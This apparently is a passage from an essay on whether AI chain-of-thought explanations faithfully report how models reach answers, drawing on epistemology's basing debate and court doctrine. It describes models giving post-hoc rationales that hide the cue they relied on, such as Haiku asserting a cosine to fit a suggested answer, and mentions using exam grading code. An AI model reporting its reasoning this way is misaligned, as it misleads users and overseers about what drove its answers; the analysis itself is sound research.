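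Philosophers of science have long separated how people arrive at new ideas from how they validate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the explicit distinction to the 19th century. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach gave the two sides their usual names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. Norton's *Reichenbach Experience Prediction* reproduces a passage in which Reichenbach contrasts a thinker's way of finding a theorem with "his way of presenting it before a public". He called the presentable version a rational reconstruction. Readers accept a mathematician's published proof without the false starts, and Reichenbach thought such a proof comes close to being a rational reconstruction.

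Leplin (2020) explains in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification* that the context of discovery includes both how people first came to an idea and how they actually scrutinised and judged it, and that only the approval the idea deserves is supposed to matter to the theory of knowledge. On this view, where a model got B and why it accepted its own argument for B are both irrelevant.

A constructed route could therefore be a respectable rational reconstruction if it were labeled that way. But a chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many readers use it as one.

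### When checking the argument is not enough

The case for ignoring the origin assumes that the reader has checked the whole argument. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of them is wrong, and a reader checks five at random. The reader will miss the mistake 75% of the time. The reader has to trust whatever process produced the unchecked steps, so the origin matters. In the trigonometry problem described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a cosine as 0.8 because the suggested answer required that value. A reader without a calculator would probably have assumed that the model had calculated it.

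Selective evidence can mislead even a reader who checks every step. This can't happen with a valid proof, because adding true premises never undoes its conclusion. But most arguments in medicine or lending depend on weighing evidence, and one omitted fact can reverse their conclusions. Suppose ten unrelated facts bear on whether the answer is B or C, five on each side, and each doubles the odds of the answer it favours. Someone who starts with even odds and hears all ten will end with even odds. A writer who already knows the answer has to be B can mention only the five facts that favour it. A reader who takes those for the full list will put the odds of B at 32 to 1, or 97%, and will find nothing false in the argument. A reader who knew the writer had started from B would naturally ask what other facts there were.

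A false account of what caused an answer also leads to bad predictions about the next case. A model might read chest scans at a clinic where the file names happen to include a radiologist's provisional diagnosis. It relies on the file names and is right 95% of the time, but its explanations cite shadows and outlines in the scans. A second clinic, whose file names are only numbers, buys the model after reading those explanations, and there it is right 70% of the time. The explanations did little harm to patients at the first clinic, who needed only the diagnosis, but they led the second clinic to believe it was buying a model that made its diagnoses from the scans.

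### Believing something for a reason

Philosophers who study knowledge discuss a similar problem in people. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She disregards it and concludes that the defendant is guilty because a coin toss comes up heads. She has good reasons for her belief, but she doesn't hold it for those reasons.

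The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. Most philosophers think a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason in this way.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that any theory of justification has to consider what causes or sustains a belief. In one of his examples, a fraudulent logic teacher tells Humperdink that any statement joining at least 40 alternatives with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink accepts such a statement because of this rule. He doesn't notice that one of the alternatives is "I exist", which guarantees that the whole statement is true whenever he believes it. His belief is unjustified because he didn't base it on that guarantee.

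Goldman separates two uses of "justified". In the ex ante use, a proposition is justified for someone if it is suitable for them to believe, given what they already have to go on. The ex post use applies to a belief someone holds, and whether it is justified depends on how they came to hold it. A sound derivation of B gives its reader good grounds to believe B, but it doesn't show that the model reached B properly. These theories are about people's beliefs, but a model can write down a reason without having used it, whether or not it has beliefs.

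### The lawyer who trusted the cards

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published a case meant to show that causes don't matter in this way. A lawyer is defending a man accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that the client committed seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves this.

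The lawyer recognises that the argument is sound. But like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that the police have caught the killer of all eight victims, and only his faith in the cards overcomes that wish. If he lost that faith, he would go back to thinking his client guilty, although the evidence would be the same.

Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he has a sound argument and understands it. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, discusses the same idea in Lehrer's later book *Theory of Knowledge*, where Lehrer accuses his opponents of a "causal fallacy", that of confusing reasons with causes. In the book's example, Mr. Raco's racism leads him to believe that members of a certain race are prone to a certain disease. He later becomes a doctor and finds proper evidence that they are. Lehrer writes, "Prejudice gives Mr. Raco conviction,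 but reason gives him justification for acceptance."

The usual reply is that the evidence now sustains Raco's belief, since he would keep it if he stopped being a racist. Lehrer answers that the story can be changed so that Raco wouldn't keep it. For example, losing his racism might upset his whole view of the world so much that he would lose all his beliefs.

Goldman wrote in a footnote that if the cards alone fix the lawyer's belief, it seems "intuitively wrong" to call it knowledge or even a justified belief. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) quotes Robert Audi's fuller reasons. Audi argued that the lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the reading had gone the other way. Given his faith in the cards, he would also have believed his client innocent even if the client had been guilty, so he was lucky that his belief was true.

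Turri adds an argument that doesn't depend on the lawyer. If we learned that an eyewitness's testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, a juror believed the defendant was guilty, we would conclude that the testimony wasn't the juror's reason. Reasons therefore make a difference, and Turri thinks only a causal theory of reasons can explain how. He admits that he has found no way to show that the lawyer lacks knowledge without assuming the point in dispute.

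Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* defends much of Lehrer's view with a simpler case. Brain scientists have altered a lawyer so that evidence about her client's guilt can't affect her belief about it. She still reasons carefully, sees that the evidence supports his innocence, and believes he is innocent. Bondy and Carter hold that she has drawn an ordinary inference, and that her belief rests on the evidence because she takes the evidence to be a good reason for it. They concede that Lehrer's original lawyer may lack knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

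Their test would be of little use for a model. In all 80 tagged runs that end in B, the model presents its derivation as a good reason for B, so the test can't separate the runs in which the tag was necessary from the others.

### What would have caused the belief?

Marshall Swain tried to keep a causal account of what a belief rests on while agreeing with Lehrer that the lawyer's belief rests on the argument. On his account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it in the right circumstances. To apply this to the lawyer, Swain imagines that the cards are gone but the lawyer still has both the argument and the belief. Removing the cards alone would leave him believing his client guilty, so his wish to see one killer blamed for everything must be gone too. Without that wish, the argument would have convinced him.

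In the running example, the obvious version is to remove the tag and count how often the model still answers B, which it does in 30% of runs. Swain's version is roughly like looking only at those runs and asking whether the derivation produced B in them. It may have done so in all of them. The derivations in the tagged runs could then pass his test, even though at least 50 of those 80 answers needed the tag.

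Turri objects to Swain's account with an example from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins. Pedro Martinez spends the game in the clubhouse, but would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't played. Martinez meets Swain's condition but makes no difference to the result.

Joseph Tolliver's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks as perhaps the best, uses an example closer to what models do. A student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to complete a swing. She also knows how to calculate length from period. If she had held the same beliefs about length and period without measuring anything, her belief about the period would have led her to her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, even though she calculated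 the period from the length. The theory would make the same mistake with Haiku, treating its cosine of 0.8 as the basis for its answer of 4, although the model calculated the cosine from the 4.

Kevin McCain avoids this by considering what happens when someone intervenes on a belief's causes. On his account, a belief rests on a set of reasons only if each reason directly causes it and the reasons together would sustain it if all its other direct causes were removed. The lawyer's argument doesn't meet the second condition, because he would lose his belief without the cards. The transplant test is a similar intervention, in which a researcher keeps the derivation, removes the tag and sees which answer the model gives.

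The word "direct" in McCain's definition has an odd consequence. If a professor's opinion only shapes the model's sentences, and those sentences then lead to B, the opinion is not a direct cause of B, so B would rest on the derivation alone. McCain accepts this kind of result for people, and replies that a belief can depend on things it doesn't rest on. In these terms, a nudged derivation may correctly state what B rests on but leave out something B depends on, which a reader would need to know to predict the model's next answer.

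Everyone in this debate accepts that the cards keep the lawyer's belief in place. They disagree about whether his belief counts as knowledge, which research on faithfulness doesn't have to settle. A jury that can follow his argument in court doesn't need to hear about the cards. But someone who reads the argument and wants to hire him for another trial needs to know about them, because next time there may be no sound argument to find.

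### When the cue is good evidence

Audi's objections depend on the cards being unreliable. Korcz asks the reader to suppose instead that the cards are always right and that the lawyer knows this. Trusting them would then be rational, and the argument from the evidence would only add to the good reason the lawyer already had for the conclusion.

Some cues are like these improved cards. If a professor is right about 90% of questions of a certain kind, and a model working alone is right about 60%, the model should usually follow the professor. The model often can't tell that a particular professor is wrong, so following one can be reasonable even though it looks like a failure of reasoning in experiments, where researchers tend to plant wrong opinions. The model is at fault for leaving the professor out of its explanation.

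That omission can do harm even when the professor is right. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two equally likely diagnoses, and a colleague who is right 80% of the time favours one of them. The doctor tells the model this and asks for its diagnosis. The model picks the same one and supports it with a tidy argument from the symptoms. If the model is also right 80% of the time and reached its answer independently, the chance that they are both right is about 94%. If it followed the colleague, the chance is still 80%, and the doctor has counted the colleague's opinion twice.

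A belief can have a good source even if the believer is unaware of it. Korcz imagines a bar that sends its customers subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. Customers who respond reliably to the messages might well know that the bar sells pretzels, although they are unaware of what caused the belief. But they couldn't help anyone else judge whether to trust that belief.

Disclosure doesn't make every cue acceptable. If a model wrote that it had rejected a loan because of the applicant's religion, its explanation might be faithful, but the lender still shouldn't use the decision. The same applies to an answer that the model took from grading code during an exam. A reader mainly needs to know whether a model relied on an expert's opinion, but the model shouldn't rely on an applicant's religion or on grading code at all.

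### How far the comparison with courts holds

Courts and researchers trace influence for different purposes. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter the police, so a judge may exclude evidence, such as the 270 bales of marijuana in *Murray*, without doubting that it is genuine. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in that case that the independent-source doctrine rests on policy rather than on "such metaphysical analysis" as whether police can cleanly seize the same object twice.

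A researcher has no such policy to apply, and wants to find out what caused an answer and how far to trust the next one. A user has no reason to discard an answer known to be correct just because a tag prompted it, and discarding it would not by itself deter the model from anything. Deterrence makes more sense for the people who run models. If a company knew that a cue was driving its model's decisions, and showed customers only explanations that left out the cue, it would be doing something close to parallel construction.

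The evidence also differs. Someone can often establish when an officer formed an intention and when the officer acted on it, but a tag's influence may be spread across a model's whole computation, with no earlier moment to identify. An AI agent that logs its steps is an exception, because the log may show that the agent chose B before opening the document that named B.

These differences affect some legal tests much more than others:

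| Legal test | How it applies to a model |
|---|---|
| Would the officers have sought the warrant anyway? | It survives as a rate, which a researcher can measure by rerunning the model without the cue. |
| Did the unlawful search prompt their decision? | It survives as a question about causes. The part about intentions drops out. |
| Is the application sufficient without the tainted statements? | It survives in part. A researcher can remove the cue, but the cue may have shaped every sentence that remains. |
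| Do the facts support the officers' account? | It survives, and reruns make it easier to apply. |
| Did a separate team find the evidence? | It survives, and a fresh run is easier to shield than a detective. |
| How much time passed, and what happened in between? | It mostly fails within a single run, though it can apply to an agent with logged steps. |
| How flagrant was the misconduct? | It fails for the model. It can apply to people who plant or hide a cue. |

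Disclosure matters more with models than in court. The defendants in *Murray* could challenge the break-in at a later hearing, but a model's user usually has no similar chance to challenge how the model reached its answer. If the model followed a professor's opinion for good reason, saying so would let the user decide how much weight to give that opinion.
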